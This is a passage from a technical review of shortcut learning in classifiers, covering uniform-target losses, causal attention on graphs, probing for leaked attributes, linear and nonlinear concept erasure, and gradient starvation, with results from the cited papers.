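where m is the gap between its two highest probabilities, and α and β are settings. With β = 4 and α = 1, a wrong prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives a weight of about 25, while one of (0.55, 0.45) gives about 1.5. The student therefore pays most attention to the teacher where its own early layers are confidently wrong.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary distillation | Worst group, best other distillation method | Worst group, DeDiER |
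|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.9% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Online comments | 74.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 51.0% | 77.9% | 78.9% |

These results support the idea that early layers can reveal reliance on a shortcut. They are not evidence for the uniform target, because DeDiER reweights the examples and leaves the features in place. DeDiER also depends on a teacher that already resists the shortcut and on group labels for the validation data, which Tiwari and colleagues used for tuning.

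*Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (Fasth and Singh, 2025) replaced the confidence gap with an estimate of the head's uncertainty. On MultiNLI, the student's average accuracy was 83.5% with the head at the third of six layers and 83.2% with it at the last. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy, so the effect on the shortcut is unknown. Its formula gives more weight to examples on which the head is uncertain, whereas DeDiER gives more weight to confident mistakes.

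## Graph classifiers with a uniform target on the discarded subgraph

A graph can describe a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In graph classification, a model receives a whole graph and predicts one label for it, such as whether the molecule causes genetic mutations. The usual model is a graph neural network, which gives each node a vector of features, repeatedly updates that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and combines all the node vectors into one representation of the graph.

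These networks can learn shortcuts too. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of molecules that cause mutations because they contain a nitro group (NO₂). If most such molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, a network may rely on the rings and misclassify harmless molecules that have them. The data usually doesn't mark which atoms matter, so the paper's method, Causal Attention Learning (CAL), learns to split each graph into a part that should determine the label and a remainder, and applies the uniform target to the remainder.

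### Two masks and three losses

CAL first computes features for every node with an ordinary graph network. A small network then turns each node's features into two attention scores that add up to one, and another does the same for each edge. The two scores are the node's or edge's weights in the "causal" and "trivial" parts of the graph.

Each part passes through its own graph layer and classifier. Let h_c and h_t be the representations of the causal and trivial parts, z_c and z_t the class probabilities predicted from them, y the true class and u the uniform distribution. The three losses, averaged over the training graphs, are:

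- L_sup = −log z_c(y)
- L_unif = KL(u ‖ z_t)
- L_caus = −log z_mix(y), where z_mix = Φ(h_c + h_t′)

In the third loss, h_t′ is the trivial part of a graph picked at random from the same batch, and Φ is another classifier. The whole network trains to minimise L_sup + λ₁L_unif + λ₂L_caus. Predictions on new graphs use only the causal part.

The third loss is based on the backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

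P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

Here Y is the label, C is the causal part, s ranges over the kinds of trivial part, and do(C) means setting the causal part rather than observing it. If most nitro groups in the data come with carbon rings, an ordinary average over molecules with a nitro group mainly describes molecules with rings. The formula weights each kind of trivial part by its frequency in the whole dataset. Swapping parts between real molecules could break chemical rules, so CAL adds the parts' representations together instead.

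### Why the intended split does not minimise the uniform-target loss

Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 artificial graphs with a shortcut they could control. Each graph has a base, which is either a binary tree ("Tree") or a randomly grown network ("BA"), and a motif attached to a node of the base. The label is the motif's shape, either House, Cycle, Grid or Diamond. In the version with the strongest link between House and Tree, 90% of Houses have a Tree base, compared with 10% of each of the other shapes. In the test set, both bases are equally common for every shape.

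Among 400 training graphs, 100 of each shape, 120 have a Tree base, and 90 of those contain a House. Guessing the shape from the base alone would be right 45% of the time, compared with 25% without the base.

Suppose that the masks find the intended split, with the motif in the causal part and the base in the trivial part. A classifier trained to predict the label from the trivial part would give House a probability of 75% and each other shape 8.3% when the base is a Tree. For a BA base, it would give House 3.6% and each other shape 32.1%. The uniform-target loss would then average 0.37 nats. The masks could reduce it to its minimum of zero by moving the base into the causal part, since whatever leaves one part enters the other.

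The supervised loss does not prevent this move and may even encourage it, because the base helps to predict the label whenever the network has trouble recognising the motif. The conflict disappears only if each base is equally common across all the shapes, so that the base carries no information about the label. If the trivial classifier is accurate, the intended split therefore minimises the uniform-target loss only when there is no shortcut. Yue and colleagues' text classifier avoided this problem because people had labelled the shortcut phrases in advance, so the model could not exclude them from the uniform-target loss.

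In CAL, the uniform target may have little effect. Nothing trains the trivial classifier to predict the label, so it can satisfy the target by outputting a uniform distribution for every input, however the graph is split. Alvi and colleagues avoided this by repeatedly retraining their secondary heads on the true labels. Sui and colleagues do not report how well a newly trained classifier could predict the label from CAL's trivial part, so their results do not show whether that part is uninformative.

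In the extreme case, the masks could assign nearly the whole graph to the causal part. The uniform-target loss could then be close to zero, the mixing loss would be almost an ordinary classification loss, and CAL would behave much like an ordinary graph network. Sui and colleagues argue that this is not the best solution because the causal part shares more information with the label than the full graph does. That cannot be true, because CAL computes the causal part from the full graph. A network may learn more easily from a graph with less irrelevant structure, but the Tree helps predict the label in the biased training data.

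The paper's pictures of the masks suggest that this collapse did not happen, at least in the examples shown. The nodes and edges with the highest weights in the causal part are mostly in the motif or, for handwritten digits converted into graphs, on the digit.

### What random mixing adds

The mixing loss acts on the shortcut more directly. In the original training graphs, 10% of Cycles and 90% of Houses have a Tree base. If the split is right, random mixing pairs each motif with a Tree 30% of the time, which is the overall frequency of Trees. The base then doesn't predict the label, so the classifier has to use the motif. This has the same effect as reweighting the training data to remove the correlation, but doesn't require labels for the base.

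Mixing works less well if the split is wrong. When a House and its Tree are both in the causal part, they stay together in every mixture, so the Tree still predicts the label. Mixing may still help early in training, when each part probably contains some of the base and some of the motif. A mixture then contains pieces of a random base as well as the graph's own, which makes the base a less reliable clue. The motif becomes less reliable in the same way, but the network gains more by moving the motif into the causal part, because the motif fully determines the label.

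Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*, tested how much the split matters, using artificial graphs with known causes. When they split the graphs correctly and replaced the shortcut part with a fixed graph that carried no information, accuracy returned almost to its level without a shortcut. When they wrongly treated some of the shortcut as causal and left it in place, accuracy fell as the mislabeled share grew. They tested six graph networks but not CAL.

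Gao and colleagues also object to treating a whole subgraph as a single cause. They prove that merging many nodes and edges into one variable can violate the assumptions of causal inference, because some elements of the "causal" part may influence the remainder while others are influenced by it. The backdoor adjustment motivates CAL's mixing loss, but it does not guarantee that the result is a causal effect.

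### Accuracy with and without a shortcut

Sui and colleagues added CAL to three standard graph networks, GCN, GIN and GAT, which differ in how they combine the features of neighbouring nodes. The table gives test accuracy in percent without and with CAL. In the first column, the shortcut is reversed, so that 90% of Houses have a BA base.

| Network | 90% of Houses on BA | No shortcut | 90% of Houses on Tree |
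|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9 → 89.4 | 90.9 → 95.1 | 86.0 → 93.3 |
| GIN | 87.5 → 93.2 | 96.7 → 96.9 | 89.6 → 95.3 |
| GAT | 84.6 → 92.4 | 92.7 → 96.7 | 87.6 → 92.6 |

CAL improved every result, but GCN gained 4.2 points even without a shortcut. It gained 4.4 points when Houses were mostly on BA bases, so almost none of that gain was specific to the shortcut. When Houses were mostly on Trees, it gained 7.3 points, about three more than without a shortcut. The effect is clearer for GIN, which gained 5.7 and 5.6 points on the biased data and only 0.2 on the unbiased data.

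The accuracy lost to the shortcut is a better measure because it accounts for the general improvement. For GIN, the accuracy gap between training with and without a shortcut fell from 9.2 to 3.8 points with BA bases and from 7.1 to 1.7 with Trees. For GCN, it fell from 4.9 to 1.8 with Trees but only from 6.0 to 5.7 with BA bases. The two biased datasets are mirror images, so the difference between their results shows how much the effect depends on details such as which base is easier to recognise. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary across repeated runs.

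The pattern of errors is further evidence that CAL reduced reliance on the base. When Houses appeared mostly on Tree bases, the ordinary GCN misclassified other motifs on Tree bases mainly as Houses, but it almost never made this mistake on BA bases. The errors were much less concentrated with CAL.

CAL also raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points in all 24 comparisons on eight real datasets of molecules, proteins, social networks and images converted into graphs. Sui and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between training and test data are widespread, although they did not introduce any such difference into these datasets, and CAL also helped on artificial graphs that had none. On the six datasets for which they report the variation between test splits, 17 of the 18 gains were smaller than that variation, and the other was about equal to it.

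### Removing the mixing loss or the uniform target

To test the random mixing, Sui and colleagues added each graph's own trivial part, instead of another graph's, to its causal part. Accuracy dropped severely but stayed above that of the ordinary GCN. They suggest that the remaining advantage comes from separating causal and trivial features. But this version still had the masks, the extra layers and the uniform target, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them helped.

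They also varied the weight of the uniform target, λ₁, between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, with the mixing weight fixed at 0.5. Weights of 0.3 to 0.7 worked best, and accuracy was lower at both ends of the range. The decline at low weights is some evidence that the uniform target helps, but they report no run with a weight of zero, which would show how well the masks and random mixing work on their own.

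*Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (Hoang and Lee, 2026) did report a version without the uniform target. Its system, CaMol, learns to predict a new property of molecules from a few labelled examples. Like CAL, it divides each molecule into causal and remaining parts, but it mixes in chemically meaningful groups of atoms from other molecules. Its loss on the remaining part is KL(p‖u), and minimising this maximises the entropy of p.

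Removing the uniform-target loss lowered the AUC on all six test datasets when CaMol learned from five examples of each class. The drop ranged from 0.4 percentage points on ToxCast to 1.9 on Tox21, both collections of toxicity measurements. These are the most direct measurements of what the uniform target contributes, but the table of results may contain an error. Five of the six scores without the uniform target are identical to those in the row for CaMol without mixing, and the sixth differs by one digit. The row without the mixing loss should match the version without mixing, but its scores are different. If the labels for the two losses were accidentally swapped, removing the uniform target actually lowered the AUC by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

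Under either reading, CaMol did better with the uniform target. Hoang and Lee tested it on new properties, but they did not create a known shortcut or change one while keeping the causal part fixed. The gain may therefore come from better general learning from few examples rather than less reliance on a shortcut.

*Enhancing Out-of-distribution Generalization on Graphs via Causal Attention Learning* (Sui, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extends CAL into CAL+. According to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024), CAL+ stores trivial features in a memory bank to make the random mixtures more varied, and encourages graphs of the same class to have similar causal features. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applies both the uniform target and random mixing to images.

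### Letting the discarded part predict the label

Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, reject the uniform target's assumption that the discarded subgraph is noise. They point out that a molecule's weight does not cause toxicity but is strongly correlated with it, so a discarded subgraph that reveals the weight should predict toxicity to some extent. They argue that treating this subgraph as noise makes a model assign all the information about the label to the causal part. This is the same problem as with the House and its Tree.

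Their method does the opposite of CAL and trains the remainder to predict the label. In terms of mutual information I, it minimises

−I(C; Y) + αI(C; G) − βI(S; Y)

where C is the causal part, S the remainder, G the whole graph and Y the label, while α and β are weights. The first and third terms reward both parts for predicting the label, and the second limits how much of the graph the causal part retains. Because the method predicts numbers instead of classes, it trains both predictions with squared error.

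This removes the incentive to move a shortcut into the causal part, but it creates a risk that the remainder will take in some of the true cause, since that also helps it predict the label. In a test on chemical reactions, Yin and colleagues found that errors gradually increased when β was too large, which would be consistent with this problem.

They also changed the mixing loss, arguing that requiring every mixture to predict the original label, as CAL does, can make the model discard everything from the remainder. Their loss instead makes the mixture's representation similar to that of the graph that supplied the causal part and different from those of other graphs.

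To test the first change separately, Yin and colleagues omitted the mixing loss and classified motifs in graphs whose sizes differed from those in training. Accounting for the remainder's predictive power gave higher accuracy than ignoring it. This supports their objection to treating the remainder as uninformative, though the evidence comes from one artificial dataset. In an ablation on four chemical datasets, removing the new mixing loss generally hurt performance more than removing the information terms. Sui and colleagues likewise saw a sharp drop without random mixing.

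### Later benchmarks and pruning

Pruning methods don't constrain what the discarded part can predict. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pruning method called PrunE and compared it with CAL and other methods on nine tests. The motif tests use new kinds of base or different graph sizes. The others involve predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV, bind to a drug target or cross from the blood into the brain. Their test molecules differ from the training molecules in core structure ("scaffold"), size or the experiment that measured them ("assay"). The table gives accuracy for the motif tests and AUC for the rest, both in percent.

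| Test | Ordinary training | CAL | PrunE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs, new bases | 68.7 | 65.6 | 91.5 |
| Motifs, size | 51.7 | 51.2 | 66.5 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| HIV, size | 59.9 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Drug binding, scaffold | 62.8 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Drug binding, size | 61.0 | 60.9 | 65.5 |
| Drug binding, assay | 64.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 |
| Blood to brain, scaffold | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
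| Blood to brain, size | 78.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

CAL scored below ordinary training on six of the nine tests, including a 0.04-point deficit on the blood-to-brain scaffold test. All six deficits were smaller than the variation between runs, so the results do not show that CAL is harmful. But apart from the ten-point gain on the assay test, there is little evidence of the consistent improvement that Sui and colleagues found.

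The low score on motifs with new bases is consistent with CAL's earlier success on Houses and Trees. In the earlier test, both bases appeared in the training graphs, and the network had to stop associating them with particular shapes. Here it has to recognise familiar motifs on bases that were absent from training. Random mixing cannot supply those bases because it only recombines parts of the training graphs.

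PrunE learns which edges to keep by adding two terms to the ordinary classification loss. One pushes the share of edges kept towards a set budget, usually 50, 75 or 85%. The other pushes the probabilities of the lowest-scoring edges close to zero. The classification loss protects the edges that are most useful for predicting the label, so the removed edges should be mainly uninformative. Unlike CAL's losses, the budget term also discourages keeping the whole graph.

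PrunE can leave a shortcut in place. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious edges survive because they are strongly correlated with the label, but they consider it more important to preserve the whole motif. PrunE kept more of the motif's edges than three methods that try to select the stable part directly. Yao and colleagues argue that such methods may select the shortcut and discard part of the motif when the shortcut predicts the label at least as well as the motif does.

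Removing either of PrunE's two terms greatly reduced accuracy, and removing the budget reduced it more. These ablations do not test a uniform target, since PrunE never had one, but PrunE's results show that a graph classifier can generalise well without making the discarded part uninformative. On motifs with new bases, about 90% of the edges in the lowest-scoring half were base edges, although PrunE had no labels identifying them.

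## Whether the shortcut can still be read from the trained model

In CAL, the discarded subgraph may still predict the label after its classifier's output has become uniform. This could also be true of any branch that trains alongside its encoder. In text models, new probes trained on the frozen encoder have repeatedly recovered attributes that the branch could no longer predict.

### Why a head at chance proves little

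A head may be too simple to read the attribute. In the feature sieve, for example, the lower layers could encode the background as whether two activations have the same sign, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) code. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the linear head with the lowest cross-entropy outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph. The uniform-target loss is then at its minimum and produces no gradient for the encoder. But a probe with one hidden layer can still identify the background every time by comparing the signs.

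A head with enough capacity can still fail if the encoder changes faster than the head can adapt. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues observed this with a uniform target in *Topics to Avoid* (2019). They trained classifiers to predict an author's native language from English text. An ordinary classifier relied on topics, for example by labelling anyone who mentioned Sweden a Swedish speaker. Among ten languages, it scored 52.5% on posts from Europe-related forums like those in its training data and 25.7% on posts from other forums.

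The team added a head that predicted each text's mixture of topics, and trained the head and the encoder alternately. The head's output became uniform after each encoder stage, but in the next stage the head learned to predict the topics accurately again, because the encoder had only changed how it encoded them. To fix this, the team trained a new head each time, kept all the old ones, and picked one at random for each encoder update.

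They tested this remedy on essays by speakers of eleven languages. Accuracy was 61.9% on familiar essay questions and 60.4% on new ones, compared with 12.7% and 13.6% for gradient reversal, which they found very unstable. Accuracy on new questions was only 50.1% when the heads predicted topics from a standard topic model instead of the team's own measure. These results show good generalisation, but checking whether the encoder stored the topics in yet another way would require another new head.

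*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) trains a network to convert protected features into those of an unprotected model, which makes the hidden attribute easier to read. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) proves that a text encoder trained to raise a head's entropy leaks nothing about the attribute if training converges with an optimal head, but it is doubtful that training does so.

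### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used gradient reversal and compared the co-trained head with a fresh probe of the same architecture. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment, labeled using emojis that were then removed from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attribute to hide was the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were themselves predicted from location and wording.

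Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, balanced by both task label and attribute, so the task label did not help predict the attribute. After adversarial training, the co-trained head's accuracy was within four points of 50% in every case. The table gives the accuracy of fresh probes, in percent.

| Task and hidden attribute | Task accuracy, before → after | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, gradient reversal |
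|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Gradient reversal removed more than half of the leakage about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the leakage about gender. The head and the probe had the same architecture and trained on the same tweets, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap between them. The difference was that the encoder was fixed while the probe trained.

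Larger heads and stronger reversal helped in some cases, but neither helped with race in the sentiment task. Training against five heads at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race in that task to 54.8%, but with ten heads the network could not learn the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment, giving each sentiment an 80:20 racial split, the probe reached 60.6% accuracy after standard reversal and 64 to 69% with larger heads. They still trained and tested this probe on balanced data.

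*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a reply that Elazar co-wrote, questioned whether the gender and age results applied beyond the original sample. After adversarial training, probes still identified gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on tweets from the same collection by people absent from the training data. On data from other sources, most results were close to chance, though accuracy for age in blogs was 55.1%. Probes of the ordinary network also failed to transfer, and their accuracy for age fell from 67.9% to between 50 and 51%.

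The original probes may therefore have learned quirks of one collection. But a probe trained on tweets can fail on hotel reviews even if the features of hotel reviews encode the attribute. Testing whether they do would require training a probe on hotel reviews. The reply also did not cover race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had reported 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 new tweets.

The size of these gaps may differ with a uniform target, whose gradient stays strong when the head is confident. The underlying problem remains, because both losses train the encoder against particular heads. *Topics to Avoid* found the same problem with an exact uniform target, and after entropy maximisation, Roy and Boddeti's fresh adversary still identified lighting at twice the chance rate. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, a fresh probe also recovered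 hidden attributes, but its accuracy mostly fell as adversarial training became stronger, so such training can reduce leakage without eliminating it.

### Clues in the second sentence

Clark and colleagues' task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. In the SNLI dataset, a model that sees only the hypothesis can reach about 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often signal a contradiction.

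In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues attached a head that predicted the answer from the hypothesis encoding alone, and reversed its gradient. The head ended up predicting poorly, while the full model's test accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis encodings did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model.

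Much of the information may have come from the pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. A probe reached 63.3% even when an encoder with random weights was applied to the same vectors. A uniform target would have the same limitation, because it can change only the layers that receive its gradient. Removing the information completely would also be undesirable, because the hypothesis, like the question in visual question answering, is an essential input as well as a shortcut.

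A second method paired hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient into the hypothesis encoder. At strong settings, the probe was less accurate than it was on the random encoder. However, the best version lowered test accuracy to 78.3%, and accuracy on a subset chosen to lack hypothesis clues from 68.0% to 55.6%. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that this subset may still contain some clues, but acknowledge that the encoder may instead have lost useful information.

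### Less reliance with more leakage

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested methods that reweight training examples or combine the main model with a biased one, as Clark and colleagues did in visual question answering. None of the methods used a uniform target or gradient reversal. One shortcut was word overlap, where models tend to answer that the premise implies the hypothesis when the premise contains all the hypothesis's words.

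They trained linear probes to detect overlap on balanced data and measured compression, which is how much the features shorten a description of the probe's labels. Higher compression means a probe can extract the property more easily. Ordinary training on the MultiNLI dataset gave a compression of 3.2 and a probe accuracy of 88.8%. One of the reweighting methods raised these to 4.9 and 93.0%. Yet the model relied less on overlap, as its accuracy on sentence pairs that violate the shortcut rose from 38.9% to 74.0%.

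Improved robustness correlated positively with compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26). Each correlation covered only six to eight models. But two methods improved robustness on SNLI without making overlap easier to extract than after ordinary training. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) later found that a contrastive method, which works on the features directly, made several shortcuts harder to extract, while the other methods in its comparison made them easier to extract.

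A model may need to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it, which could explain why both robustness and leakage increased. Reweighting does not penalise the encoder for revealing the shortcut, so this finding does not mean that a uniform target would increase leakage.

### When a probe reads the core feature

A successful probe can also be misleading. A representation may contain information that the task does not need, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. The probe may also use a different feature from the one it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the intended feature would give perfect accuracy.

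Suppose one number represents the background, positive for grass, and another represents the animal, positive for a cow. The common cases are cows on grass at (1, 1) and camels on sand at (−1, −1). The rare ones are camels on grass at (3, −1) and cows on sand at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the background number identifies every background correctly, and the closest points are 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also identifies every background correctly, and every point is 1.41 from its boundary. A probe trained to maximise the distance to the closest points therefore gives the animal as much weight as the background.

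Using such a probe to remove the background can destroy the core feature. One method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly deletes the direction that a linear probe uses. In this example, the first deletion moves the common cows and the common camels to the same point, (0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. When Kumar, Tan and Sharma applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, the classifiers also eventually lost the ability to do the main task. In a synthetic test where they stopped INLP early, altering the attribute changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

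They also prove that, under certain assumptions, two encoders can give an adversarial head the same accuracy even though only one of them has removed the attribute. The encoder that keeps it can even achieve a lower overall loss. For example, suppose the representation is the single number s + 0.2b, where s is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and all combinations are equally common. A linear probe for the background, trained with cross-entropy, is right half the time. But its probabilities range from about 0.38 to 0.62, and its cross-entropy is 0.674, slightly below the 0.693 of a constant output. A uniform-target loss would penalize this encoding, so it avoids this weakness of accuracy, although it can still miss an XOR code.

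In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but did not eliminate it. The probe's accuracy fell only to the level that the task label alone would allow, the same level it would reach if training had removed negation completely. On two Twitter tasks, adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance. It also made a classifier that had not relied on negation start to do so.

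### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure edits the features directly, without adversarial training. *LEACE* (2023) calculates the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that gives every attribute class the same average feature vector. It rescales the features to make them uncorrelated with equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. No linear predictor of the attribute can then achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, including cross-entropy. Equal class averages are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

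The guarantee covers the data used to calculate the edit. It does not cover new data, nonlinear probes or accuracy. The earlier set of 1,000 photographs, in which 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, shows what this allows. If the features are s and b, the only information left after erasure is s − 0.8b:

| Photograph | Number | Value of s − 0.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.2 |
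| Cow on sand | 50 | 1.8 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | −1.8 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | −0.2 |

The average is zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy outputs a constant. A nonlinear probe can identify the background perfectly, because the four values differ. A cut-off at zero identifies it 90% of the time, because the sign identifies the animal and the animal predicts the background that often. A refitted main head can still recognise every animal, but its score now depends on the background in the opposite direction, with cows scoring higher on sand than on grass. Erasure therefore meets its guarantee without making the prediction independent of the background.

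He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If the attribute and the task label are correlated and the features still carry linear information about the task, then the average features of images with and without the attribute can't match both across the whole dataset and within each task label. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, after *LEACE* was applied, the attribute could still be read among images with the same task label for all four image encoders.

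They found the same problem in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe of the erased features detected tubes less well overall than a prediction from the diagnosis alone. Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with *LEACE*, without a meaningful increase in leakage within diagnoses. In the photograph example, it would remove b and keep s.

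Refitting the main head can also undo some of the benefit of erasure. *LEACE* removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the average gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This is consistent with the guarantee, because erasure equalises averages over all the biographies, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

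### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Removing an attribute so that no probe can recover it is still difficult, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the problem as largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method that removes nonlinear dependence on the attribute gradually, which makes it possible to track how much task information is lost. The method gave a better trade-off than earlier ones, and it lost less task information on features from more capable models.

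Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a still better trade-off and provide a theoretical guarantee. Their encoder produces features that should be independent of the attribute, and a decoder must reconstruct the original representation from those features plus the attribute. If both conditions hold perfectly, no probe can recover the attribute from the features, and the features keep everything else. Training on a finite dataset may not achieve this, and the theory assumes that the attribute is independent of all the other information, which is not true of a shortcut. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption made the results only slightly worse, but Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the attribute is entangled with the other information.

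### A protocol for testing leakage and reliance

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a model trained with a uniform-target loss:

1. Freeze the encoder and train new probes on data it has not trained on. Test them on different people or sources, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.
2. Balance the attribute within each task label, or report results separately for each label, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the animal.
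3. Use several probes, including a linear one, one with the branch's architecture and a larger one. Train each from several random starts, and report cross-entropy as well as accuracy.
4. Run the same probes on an ordinary encoder and an untrained one, and repeat the test with shuffled attribute labels. These comparisons show how much the loss removed, how much comes from the input alone and whether the probe is memorising.
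5. Change only the shortcut in the input and measure how far the main prediction moves. If this is impossible, compare accuracy on the rare groups with that of a model trained where the attribute never varies. If the scores are 60% and 90%, Kumar, Tan and Sharma's "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. In their synthetic data, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing the input.
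6. Apply the loss to a model that already ignores the shortcut, and check that it does not start to rely on it.

If the predictions change in the fifth step, the model relies on the shortcut, whatever the probes found. If the predictions do not change but a probe succeeds, the leaked information could still matter for privacy, or if someone later trains a new head on the same features. Failed probes cannot completely rule out leakage because, as *LEACE* points out, a representation could in principle store an attribute in encrypted form.

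## Whether the loss works by changing confidence and learning order

A uniform-target loss may improve predictions without removing the shortcut from the model's representation, because a model can stop relying on a shortcut that a probe can still detect. The loss may instead work by slowing the learning of easy features or limiting the model's confidence. Other losses have these effects without a spurious branch, and some of them work well.

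A branch could slow the learning of a shortcut by shrinking the shortcut feature without removing it. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the uniform-target loss reduces these values to +0.1 and −0.1. A probe can still identify every background, but the main head's gradient on its weight for that number is a tenth as large, and the weight must be ten times as large to have the same effect. The head may therefore learn to use the animal's shape first.

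### Gradient starvation

The order of learning matters because cross-entropy produces little gradient once a prediction is confidently right. At the start of training, a network gives cow and camel equal probability, and the gradient on the logit is 0.5. If the network then uses grass to give the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01, and most photographs of cows contribute almost nothing to learning the shape of a cow. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analyse this effect in *Gradient Starvation*.

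"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" splits a network's output into separate features. Each has a strength s and a response z, which measures how much the trained network uses the feature. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the final response to j, that is, if dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two overlap slightly across the training examples. The proof covers two-class tasks and networks wide enough to behave like linear models. In a small experiment with an ordinary network, moving two classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them made the network ignore one of two useful features. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not fix this.

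Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits. Let m be the margin, the model's logit in favour of the true class, which is negative when the model is wrong. The loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as m grows. With λ = 0.1, it is lowest at m = 1.63, where the model gives the true class a probability of 0.84. If the model then becomes more confident about grass, the penalty rises on photographs it already classifies correctly, so learning a new feature becomes a better way to reduce the total loss.

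Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured digits. Colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no method could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty and 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits.

The penalised network still used colour when it had nothing else to go on, but it was less confident, and the digit's shape could now override the colour. When the team showed the networks blank images that contained only the misleading colour, both the ordinary and the penalised network scored 9.4%. The average entropy of the predictions was 0.00 nats for the ordinary network and 0.41 nats for the penalised one, which corresponds to a confidence of about 86%.

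On celebrity photographs, a version of the penalty that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version has four settings for a two-class task. The sizes of such gains are somewhat uncertain because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the coloured-digit experiment on the test conditions, and *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports tuning the four-setting version directly on test data in one experiment.

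### Why cross-entropy can favour a shortcut over a perfect core feature

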